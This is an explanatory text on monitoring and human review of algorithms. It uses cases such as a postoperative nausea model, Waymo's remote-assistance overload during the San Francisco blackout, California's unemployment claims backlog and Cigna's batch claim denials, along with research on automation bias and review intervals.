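Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, simulated the monitoring of a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They used the records of 2,434 patients from the University of California, San Francisco. The model was trained on data from patients treated between January 2018 and May 2019, including age, sex, smoking and blood tests. The researchers then replayed later records in order, starting in mid-December 2019, as if a hospital had been monitoring the model at the time.

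The chart gave an alarm in late 2020. The researchers date the change to May, when the chart's line began to climb, and a second statistical method gave much the same result. Monitoring thus took roughly half a year to confirm a change, even though the outcome appears soon after surgery. A 90-day outcome would have added about three months, and Feng and colleagues list delayed outcomes among the problems their method does not yet handle.

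The researchers had set the chart to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, which is high, and the two methods used the same patients. A real change is still quite likely, because the pandemic had altered the mix of operations and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The alarm could not distinguish between these causes, and the researchers say a hospital would need a dedicated team to do so.

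Treatment makes this kind of monitoring harder. If a doctor gives extra drugs to a patient the model considers high-risk, and the patient feels fine, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the drugs worked. Feng and colleagues therefore monitored only patients who had received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs. But the more doctors trust a model, the fewer high-risk patients remain to monitor. In simulations, excessive trust delayed the alarm substantially when the risks changed most for high-risk patients, but hardly at all when they changed across the whole range. A hospital can deal with this, if ethical, by withholding the model's advice for some randomly chosen patients. Eva's tests on uncertain types of traveller served a similar purpose.

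The researchers also tested a version that retrained itself after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. Its monitoring chart gave no alarm, but the comparison with the unchanged model is not quite fair, because monitoring of the retrained version began only in October 2020, after the probable change. The model's ranking score, where 0.5 means guessing, fell to 0.59 early in the pandemic, and retraining raised it to 0.63, which is still weak. The chart checked whether predicted risks matched actual rates, and a model can pass that test but be little help in deciding which patient needs the drugs.

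### How long to leave between reviews

Monitoring will miss some faults, so the organisation still needs scheduled reviews. Frequent reviews take up staff time, while rare ones leave faults in place for longer. Suppose a review costs c, a new fault starts on an average fraction f of days, and an undetected fault does harm worth d each day. Reviewing the algorithm every T days then costs c / T a day.

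A fault can start at any point between two reviews. Some start just after a review and wait almost the full interval, others start just before the next one, and on average a fault waits T / 2 days, as GlobalSpec's *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also concludes. Undetected faults therefore cost f × d × T / 2 a day, which gives:

total cost per day = c / T + f × d × T / 2

As T grows, the cost of reviews falls and the cost of faults rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, and solving for T gives:

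T = √(2c / (f × d))

Suppose a review of the nurse-call algorithm, which chooses the outpatients a nurse should ring, costs $4,000 in staff time, and a fault does $2,000 of harm a day. In ordinary times, a fault appears about once in 500 days, and the formula gives a review interval of √(8,000 / 4), or about 45 days. In a disruption, faults might appear once in 20 days, and the interval shrinks to √(8,000 / 100), or about 9 days. Because the formula takes a square root, a 25-fold rise in the fault rate makes reviews only five times as frequent.

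If the hospital kept its 45-day schedule during the disruption, the algorithm would be faulty for about 27 of every 45 days, and faults and reviews together would cost about $1,290 a day. With reviews every nine days, it would be faulty for less than two of every nine, at a cost of about $830 a day. (These figures allow for the fact that an algorithm that is already faulty cannot become faulty again before someone repairs it.)

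The formula comes from the theory of inspecting machines whose failures are found only by inspection. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, describe a well-known model by Barlow and colleagues that balances the cost of inspections against the cost of undetected failure. The exact solution is laborious to compute. When Kaio and Osaki compared it with three simpler methods in an example, the total costs differed by less than 1%, and they recommended using whichever method is convenient. Rodrigues Dias (1990), in *Some approximate inspection policies for a system with imperfect inspections*, credits the square-root formula to Nakagawa and Yasui, who published it in 1979. For the disruption example, the exact condition in that paper gives an interval of 8.3 days. The simple formula gives 8.9 days and adds only about 0.3% to the cost.

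The formula also works fairly well with bad guesses. An interval twice or half as long as the best one adds about 25% to the cost, as long as faults are rare compared with reviews. The guess for f or d has to be wrong by a factor of four to make the interval wrong by a factor of two. This matters because nobody knows f at the start of a disruption. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers an alternative schedule that minimises the worst possible cost when the probability of failure is unknown. Most organisations would probably do better to guess a high fault rate and correct it after a few reviews.

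Several of the formula's assumptions are doubtful in a disruption. It treats a fault as equally likely on any day, but a lockdown can break an algorithm on its first day. A trigger should therefore start the first review immediately, and the nine-day interval should apply only afterwards. The formula also assumes that each day of a fault does the same harm and that the fault lasts until someone finds it, but the Munich surgery model recovered by itself within months. If half the staff are ill, a review costs more than $4,000. If the cost doubles, the best interval grows by about 40%.

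Outcomes can also expose a fault without a review. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models a system whose symptoms appear some time after it fails. For the nurse-call algorithm, the symptoms would be bad outcomes about 90 days later, so a review every nine days can find a fault nearly three months sooner. An electricity forecast shows its errors within a day, so reviewing it every nine days just to detect faults would achieve little.

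### Reviews that miss faults

The formula assumes that a review always finds a fault if there is one. If a review finds it with probability w, it takes 1 / w reviews on average to find the fault, and the average wait rises from half an interval to T × (1 / w − 1/2). For example, if each review finds half of the faults, a fault lasts one and a half intervals on average, three times as long as with perfect reviews.

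Rodrigues Dias corrects the formula for reviews that miss some faults by multiplying the interval by √(w / (2 − w)), where w is the share of faults a review finds. The nine-day interval becomes about seven days if reviews find 80% of faults, and about five if they find half. In theory, the best schedule for imperfect reviews is irregular. But in the cases Rodrigues Dias calculated, the best regular schedule cost at most 6% more, so an organisation can keep a simple timetable.

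The correction assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the reviewers never look at patients the algorithm did not flag, they will miss the same fault every time, even if they meet every five days. The hospital would do better to vary the reviews, for example by checking alerts at one and unflagged patients at the next.

Reviewers can also report faults that do not exist. Kaio and Osaki account for this with a penalty for taking a working system out of use too early. For a hospital, the equivalent would be the harm patients suffer while a sound algorithm is switched off.

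### How many cases to examine

Reviewers usually check a sample of past decisions. If they find no errors in 300 cases chosen at random, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, the chance of finding no errors would be at most about 5% (0.99^300). In general, if n randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the organisation can say with the same confidence that the error rate is below roughly 3/n.

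| Cases checked without an error | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error in the 300 cases raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. The table also shows why a sample with no errors can miss a problem in one group. If the 300 cases come equally from ten groups of patients, each group has only 30, and the error rate in any one of them could still be almost 10%.

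The sample should include only cases from after the change. In the second week of a lockdown, a random sample of the past three months' decisions would mostly show how well the algorithm worked before the lockdown. The sample should also be random, since cases that staff complained about will contain far more errors than usual.

Random samples are almost useless for finding very rare errors. In the bank example, the change in thieves' habits raised missed frauds from 40 to 140 a day, among nearly 100,000 payments that the detector passed. A sample of 300 passed payments would contain 0.12 frauds on average before the change and 0.42 after it, so most samples would contain none in either case.

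The bank would do better to sample payments where it expects the new frauds than to check many thousands of payments. An investigator who suspects that thieves have moved to grocery deliveries could ring 300 customers who had ordered groceries to a new address. The calls could show that the detector misses these frauds, which is enough to justify a closer look. They would not give the overall error rate, because the sample is not random.

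### A timetable for the nurse-call algorithm

Suppose the hospital now puts these methods together. In ordinary times, it reviews the nurse-call algorithm every 45 days and plots a few figures once a week. It also writes down what will happen if conditions change:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The government announces a lockdown, or the hospital admits its first patient with a new disease | A subject-matter expert goes through the inputs the same day, and reviews move to every nine days |
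| The share of patients without a recent blood test crosses its control limit | IT staff check the data feed the same day |
| Two nurses in different clinics report the same kind of mistake within a week | The patient-safety officer starts a review within two days |
| Nurses reject twice the usual share of suggestions in a week | A clinician re-reads a random sample of that week's cases |

The values in the table are examples, and a hospital should test its own values on past data. A trigger that would have fired every month last year is too sensitive.

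The hospital also needs a rule for going back to reviews every 45 days, or tired staff will let the extra reviews lapse. Suppose five reviews in a row, covering 45 days, find nothing wrong. If faults were still appearing once in 20 days, the chance of five clean reviews would be about 11%. At the ordinary rate of one in 500 days, it would be about 91%. If the hospital had thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, it should now be about 90% confident that the ordinary rate has returned.

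This calculation assumes that the reviews catch every fault, so a hospital that doubts its reviewers should wait longer. It should also wait for the first 90-day outcomes from the lockdown, which will not have arrived by the end of the fifth review and may show a fault that all five reviews missed.

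## When there are more cases than reviewers

Case review can work well for years and then fail within an hour of a disruption, because the cases that need a person start arriving together instead of one by one.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had 3,000 cars in February 2026 and about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request. A free agent answers without driving the car, then takes a request from another car.

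Suppose, using invented numbers, that each car sends one request an hour, independently of the other cars, and that each answer takes 30 seconds. The agents receive 50 requests a minute on average and can answer 140. The number of requests varies by chance, but nearly every minute will bring between 30 and 70, so the company seems to have twice the staff it needs even at its busiest.

That margin exists only while the requests are unrelated. A blackout makes hundreds of cars send requests at the same time, and a lockdown leads hundreds of thousands of people to claim unemployment benefits at once.

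### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. But the software sometimes requested confirmation that it was safe to cross, and the car waited until an agent replied.

The table combines two timelines. Waymo (2026) gave one to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. The other comes from the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

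| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark. By Waymo's account, its cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car in the way, and firefighters have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power. City dispatchers start ringing its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
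| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car blocks it |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first ask Waymo to move that car |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers report a car blocking a street near a fire. Ten minutes later, one of them is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. City staff ring again about the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

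The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo resumed most of its service the next day.

In January, Waymo refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled because it considered the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, it disclosed that 829 cars had driven in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described this as over 1,500 stalled cars, but 1,593 is the number of stops, and a car could stop more than once. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, someone had to fetch the car.

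Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, attributes the trouble to a sudden rise in requests that created a backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Even if every long stop was at one of these junctions, at least three-quarters of the crossings involved no long wait, so a minority of doubtful cases was enough to overwhelm the agents. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution in its early days and had not adapted it to a much larger fleet.

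The SFMTA reported that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, so Waymo's staff shortage worsened the city's own shortage. The city recorded 42 incidents with driverless cars, compared with six the Saturday before, and seven of the 42 involved blocked buses or trams. The city admits that it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout.

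The city considers events like the blackout certain to happen, although Waymo called it a novel challenge. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline during an emergency without getting effective help. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. He said the cars' software did not seem to have failed, but the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

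The timeline mostly supports him. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend service after requests surged, and its cars then had to return through the same dark streets, which may be why the city's worst two hours came afterwards. It is less clear that Waymo should have stopped in mid-afternoon. A single car in front of a fire engine is not enough to show a surge, although the hotline calls from 3 p.m. should have worried someone.

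More agents might not have solved everything. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than the shortage alone. He noticed in pictures that some Waymo cars were blocking others. An agent who answers the car at the back of such a jam cannot get it moving until someone frees the car at the front. The blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car without a connection cannot reach an agent, however many are on duty.

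### Changes since the blackout

Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars about dark traffic lights. The company can also replace hundreds of decisions about individual junctions with one decision to mark the whole region as blacked out. Its cars then cross junctions there "more decisively" and send fewer requests.

This also removes a human check in the conditions for which Waymo introduced it. How much that matters depends on how often agents used to tell a car not to cross. If they approved nearly every request, the check mostly caused delay, but if they refused one in twenty, the cars must now avoid those mistakes on their own. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo for a closely related figure, the share of requests in which a person's input changed the car's plan. Waymo withheld it as a trade secret in its reply (2026).

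California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted stricter rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that bear on overload:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- When emergency officials close an area electronically, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
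- Companies must report cars that become immobilised.
- Remote staff must meet standards for licensing and training.
- The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatchers who were on hold, but it does not apply to requests from the cars. The DMV's announcement mentions no limit on how long a car may wait for an agent and no minimum number of agents. The city had asked more broadly for companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to test those plans in joint exercises with local agencies.

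Three days after the provisions took effect, Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for new standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Marking a region as blacked out would not have helped with crowds or floodwater, so a company also needs remedies that work for any shared cause.

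### How many cars can one agent help?

Suppose a disruption makes each of Waymo's 3,000 cars send a request every ten minutes instead of every hour. The agents receive 300 requests a minute but can still answer only 140, so the queue grows by 160 a minute. At that rate, it would reach 4,800 requests after half an hour, more than one for every car in the fleet.

In reality, a waiting car does not send a second request, so fewer cars are left to join the queue as it grows. The queue stops growing when 1,400 cars are still driving, because they send 140 requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer. The other 1,600 are standing still, and each waits more than 11 minutes for an answer (1,600 / 140). The queue reaches most of that length within half an hour. A manager who sees it level off might think that the agents are catching up, when more than half the fleet has stopped.

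Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of machines that one person can supervise the fan-out. A common formula is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work before it needs a person, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. Fan-out, the number of machines one person can handle, is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus 1 for the machine the person is helping while the others work. If each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 3,600 / 30 + 1, or 121 cars. If each car sends a request every ten minutes, it is 21.

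Waymo has about 43 cars for each agent on duty. On these numbers, the agents can keep up in ordinary times, but they would fall behind if each car needed help more than about once every 21 minutes. Unfamiliar problems may also take longer to answer. If each takes a minute and each car needs help every ten minutes, the fan-out drops to 11 cars per agent. These figures are upper limits, because the formula assumes that machines need help one at a time. When several need it at once, some have to wait.

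The San Francisco blackout affected only part of the fleet. If all 829 cars had been in the area at once and had sent a request every ten minutes, while the rest of a 3,000-car fleet sent one an hour, the agents would have received about 119 requests a minute. Seventy agents could have handled that. Since the real team could not, the cars probably sent requests more often, the answers took longer, or fewer agents were available. Quite possibly fewer were available, because Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request.

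Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often people intervene, and that no federal standards govern this work. Waymo did tell him that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. This reduces the agents' workload on a normal day, but it doesn't help a car that will not cross until someone replies. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

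### Unemployment claims in California

A queue of people can keep growing where a queue of cars would level off, because one person's wait does not stop anyone else from applying. California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, had such a queue in 2020. The figures come from *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on finances.

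About 40,000 Californians file a claim in a normal week, but an average of 500,000 a week did so in the first two months of the pandemic. EDD's software compared each claim with government records and employers' wage data. In about 40% of claims the details did not match, often because of missing information or a minor discrepancy, and staff had to check those claims by hand.

Staff could process about 2,000 of these claims a day at the start of the pandemic. A normal week brought 16,000 (40% of 40,000), or about 2,300 a day, so EDD probably had no spare capacity even before the lockdown. From May to July 2020, 24,000 claims a day went to manual processing. By September, 1.7 million were waiting. At 2,000 a day, staff would have needed more than two years to clear them, even with no new claims.

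Much of this work achieved little. A team appointed by the governor found that EDD uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 its staff flagged for review. Meanwhile, criminals were exploiting a new federal programme for self-employed people, who had no employer to confirm their claims. Claimants could also backdate their claims, which made the first payment worth several thousand dollars. After EDD stopped backdating claims automatically, fraudulent claims to the programme fell dramatically.

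In December 2020, EDD hired a contractor to give fraud scores to nearly 10 million earlier claims. Based on the scores, EDD stopped payments on 1.1 million claims without warning, and claimants had to prove their identity to get their money. At least 600,000 of the claims were legitimate, so no more than 45% of the flags were correct. The true share may be lower, because some honest claimants gave up or had no benefits left to collect. *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2021) gives an early figure of 1.4 million suspended claims.

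The contractor's software shows how easily automation can flag more cases than staff can review, although it was new to EDD and not an existing algorithm. At their early pace, EDD's staff would have needed 550 days to manually check the flags from one batch of scores.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest response is to hire more reviewers. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the example with 3,000 cars, doubling the number of agents would cut the number of stopped cars from 1,600 to about 200.

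But reserve staff must be ready beforehand. Motional, another driverless-car company, takes about 60 days to train an agent. The disruption may also affect the reserves, as when a pandemic makes them ill. And no realistic reserve would have been enough for EDD, which needed twelve times its capacity. By January 2021, EDD was waiting for claimants to send information on at least half of its backlogged claims, and extra reviewers can do little about those.

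Ranking cases by harm can prevent the worst results of waiting, though it does not shorten the queue. Suppose 15 of the 300 requests a minute come from cars that are blocking an emergency vehicle. Agents could answer all 15 immediately and still have time for 125 others. Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had created such a triage system. Getting the information needed to rank the cases is difficult. A stopped car may have no data about an ambulance three streets away, but a city dispatcher does, so calls from dispatchers should go to the front of the queue. A benefits office could rank claims by how long each person has gone without income. It should also set a maximum wait, or the lowest-ranked claims may never reach a reviewer.

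An organisation can use sampling when it does not need a person to look at every case. EDD could have checked a random sample of 1,000 manually processed claims in half a day. If fraud was as rare as the governor's team found, about two of them would have been fraudulent. Managers would then have had good reason to pay most such claims immediately, while staff kept checking random samples in case fraud increased. Acting on the sample early matters more than its size. But sampling leaves any errors in the unsampled cases uncorrected, so it suits decisions where mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse. It does not work for cars at dark junctions, because each car needs its own answer.

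Reviewers can also make one decision for a group of similar cases, as Waymo now does with blackouts and EDD did when it ended automatic backdating. This is probably the best remedy when the cases share a cause, because reviewers can settle most of them with the same fact. If one decision about a blackout removed three-quarters of the requests, the 3,000 cars would send about 75 a minute, and the agents could easily keep up.

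A wrong group decision, however, affects every case in the group at once. EDD's suspension of 1.1 million claims was also a group decision, but it treated a doubtful score as sufficient reason to stop someone's income, whereas ending backdating changed one feature that made fraud profitable. Before making a group decision, someone should check a random sample of the cases it covers and look for exceptions. In San Francisco, for instance, police officers were directing traffic at some of the dark junctions.

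Every system also needs a default for cases that nobody reviews in time. Waymo's cars waited, which is reasonable for one car but dangerous when hundreds do it in traffic lanes. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a lane, where a human driver would not, may deserve a lower automation rating. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no agent responds. This would leave just as many vehicles waiting, but more of them would be out of the way, provided there is somewhere to pull over.

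At EDD, the default often worked against the claimant. According to LAist, the department disqualified about one in four claims during the pandemic because the claimant had not answered a request for information or the department had not processed the answer in time. At one point, each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. Claimants could appeal. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) reports that about half of EDD's denials in recent years were overturned, but someone without income may not be able to wait for an appeal.

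In July 2021, EDD began paying people by default while they waited for an eligibility interview. The Legislative Analyst's Office had suggested something similar for the suspended claims in January. It proposed warning claimants and giving them three weeks to prove their identity before stopping payments. This would have meant up to three more weeks of payments on as many as 500,000 false claims, but it would have spared at least 600,000 honest claimants a sudden loss of income. That seems a good trade, since a missed payment harms a family more than a wrongful payment harms the government. YouTube made the opposite choice in 2020 when it removed doubtful videos without review, but its mistakes seldom did as much harm.

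Finally, an organisation can reduce the number of automated decisions that need a person. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its letter that it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer cars available when necessary. This reduces service less than it seems to. In the example, if Waymo took half of its 3,000 cars off the road, about 1,400 of the other 1,500 would be moving at any time. The same number were moving when all 3,000 were out, but about 1,600 were stopped then, compared with about 100 now.

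EDD could reduce the number of claims it sent to staff. If 24,000 claims a day were 40% of applications, there were about 60,000 applications a day, and staff could keep up only if EDD referred no more than about 3% of them. In the autumn of 2020, EDD began using ID.me, which compares a claimant's photo or video with an identity document, so it could process more claims automatically. But ID.me is itself an algorithm that needs review. In early 2022, its chief executive admitted that, without its clients' knowledge, the company had also been searching for faces in large databases, a method that privacy experts consider prone to error and racial bias.

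For the example with cars, the remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Cars standing still | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | – |
| Twice as many agents | About 200 | Needs trained staff on call |
| Ranking by harm | 1,600, but the most dangerous get help first | Needs information the cars may lack |
| One decision that removes three-quarters of requests | About 40 | A mistake affects every car |
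| Pulling over while waiting | 1,600, but fewer in traffic lanes | Needs space at the roadside |
| Half the cars off the road | About 100 | Must begin before the queue forms |

Timing matters most for the last of these, because a car that is already stuck cannot drive home. The company should therefore decide in advance how many requests a minute will make it start withdrawing cars. If requests average 50 a minute with a standard deviation of about seven, a control limit three standard deviations above the average would be 71. A jump to 300 would exceed that limit in the first minute, when almost all the cars could still move.

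## Designing reviews so that people catch errors

A team of reviewers can keep its queue short by barely looking at the cases. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, described an extreme example at the health insurer Cigna. Cigna's software compares the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that the company accepts for it, and company doctors sign off on refusing the mismatched claims in batches. According to internal records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

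That comes to 100 hours of work. According to a later report reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, Cigna allowed its doctors four minutes to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance, and some complained that this was too short. At that rate, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of nearly 60 full-time doctors over two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. When patients sued, Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist.

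The records do not show how many refusals were wrong, and appeals would reveal few of the errors, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. But a doctor who never opens the file can add nothing to the software's answer. If a new disease gave physicians a good reason to order a test that was not on the list, the reviewing doctor could not discover that reason in 1.2 seconds.

### Why careful reviewers miss errors

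More time would not solve the whole problem because of automation bias, people's tendency to follow an automated output even when they have evidence that it is wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On some scans, the software marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without the software, but only 7 times with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

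The counts imply that each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experience protects people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a larger study in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In that study, though, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, and wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience.

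Some experiments probably exaggerate the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four of the others used experts doing their own kind of work. Effort matters too. In a randomised experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work.

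Attention also fades during long periods of watching. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls such declines well documented, and adds that people check a system less as it becomes more reliable.

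In preliminary research for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI assistants said that failures could "snap" them back into checking. A crash might do this, but an outdated risk score might not, because it looks much like a correct one.

People also miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they have not been watching for long. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did, probably because they gave up sooner on each picture when tools were rare.

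A good algorithm makes few errors, which may make each one easier for reviewers to miss. A disruption that makes errors common could help reviewers catch a larger share, though it may also make them more suspicious of correct outputs. A hospital could measure both effects with a test set like the one in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) assembled old mammograms with known outcomes, half of them from women with cancer, so they could compare radiologists' new readings with those from ordinary screening.

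### Does using an algorithm erode skill?

Reviewers may also lose the ability to do the work unaided, which matters most if someone pauses the algorithm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in medicine, found direct evidence of this in only one study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out growths during colonoscopies, and compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

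The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a relative fall of about a fifth. Procedures were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% at the start and 27.2% at the end. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences such as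 patients' ages.

The two results could both be right, because the margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors still allows a fall to about 23%, close to the Polish result. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. It is too early to say that loss of skill is an established fact, but it is reasonable for an organisation to treat it as a risk and test its own staff for it.

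### When a review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers also reverse some correct outputs. Suppose an algorithm gives 10,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 2% are wrong, and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors but wrongly reverse 1% of the correct outputs. They remove 120 of the 200 errors and add 98 new ones (1% of 9,800), so the review only reduces the number of wrong outputs from 200 to 178.

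If a disruption raises the error rate to 10%, the same reviewers remove 600 errors and add 90. This leaves 490 wrong outputs instead of 1,000, so the review is now far more useful. But 490 is still nearly three times the 178 errors that remained before the disruption. To get back to 178, the reviewers would have to catch 91% of the errors, so even a good review does not justify leaving a badly damaged algorithm running.

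If a share p of outputs is wrong, a review reduces the number of errors only when:

share of errors caught / share of correct outputs reversed > (1 − p) / p

The right-hand side is 49 at a 2% error rate and 9 at 10%. The reviewers in the example score 60, so they barely pass in ordinary times and pass easily in the disruption. But their performance may also change. If they are tired and confused by the new conditions, and catch only 30% of errors while reversing 5% of correct outputs, their score falls to 6, and they remove 300 errors but add 450.

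A second reviewer can help or hurt, depending on the rule for combining the two reviewers' decisions. The EDPS paper recommends a second check for critical decisions, after the first or in parallel with it. The table assumes that both reviewers are as good as the one in the example and make mistakes independently.

| Who can reverse an output | Errors left when 2% are wrong | Errors left when 10% are wrong |
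|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 1,000 |
| One reviewer | 178 | 490 |
| Two reviewers, if both agree | 129 | 641 |
| Either of two reviewers | 227 | 339 |

In ordinary times, requiring both reviewers to agree before reversing an output works best. It also adds little work, because the second reviewer sees only the 218 outputs that the first wants to reverse. In the disruption, that rule blocks too many good corrections, and letting either reviewer reverse an output leaves the fewest errors. But the second reviewer must then check over 9,000 more outputs when staff may already be short.

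Real reviewers often share blind spots, so a second one would help less than calculated. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If missing an urgent scan is ten times as harmful as moving an ordinary one up the queue, a hospital should accept many more wrong reversals.

### Experiments that combine people and AI

The narrow margin in the example is fairly typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding the AI improved results when people were better at the task, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better.

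This comparison is demanding because people working with an algorithm can do better than people alone and still count as a loss if they do worse than the algorithm alone. It also assumes that someone knows whether the people or the algorithm would do better alone. In the first week of a lockdown, an algorithm that used to outperform its reviewers may perform worse than they do, and combining the two may begin to help where it used to do harm.

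*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial from the same year that fits the average. Researchers gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Doctors who could use a large language model scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

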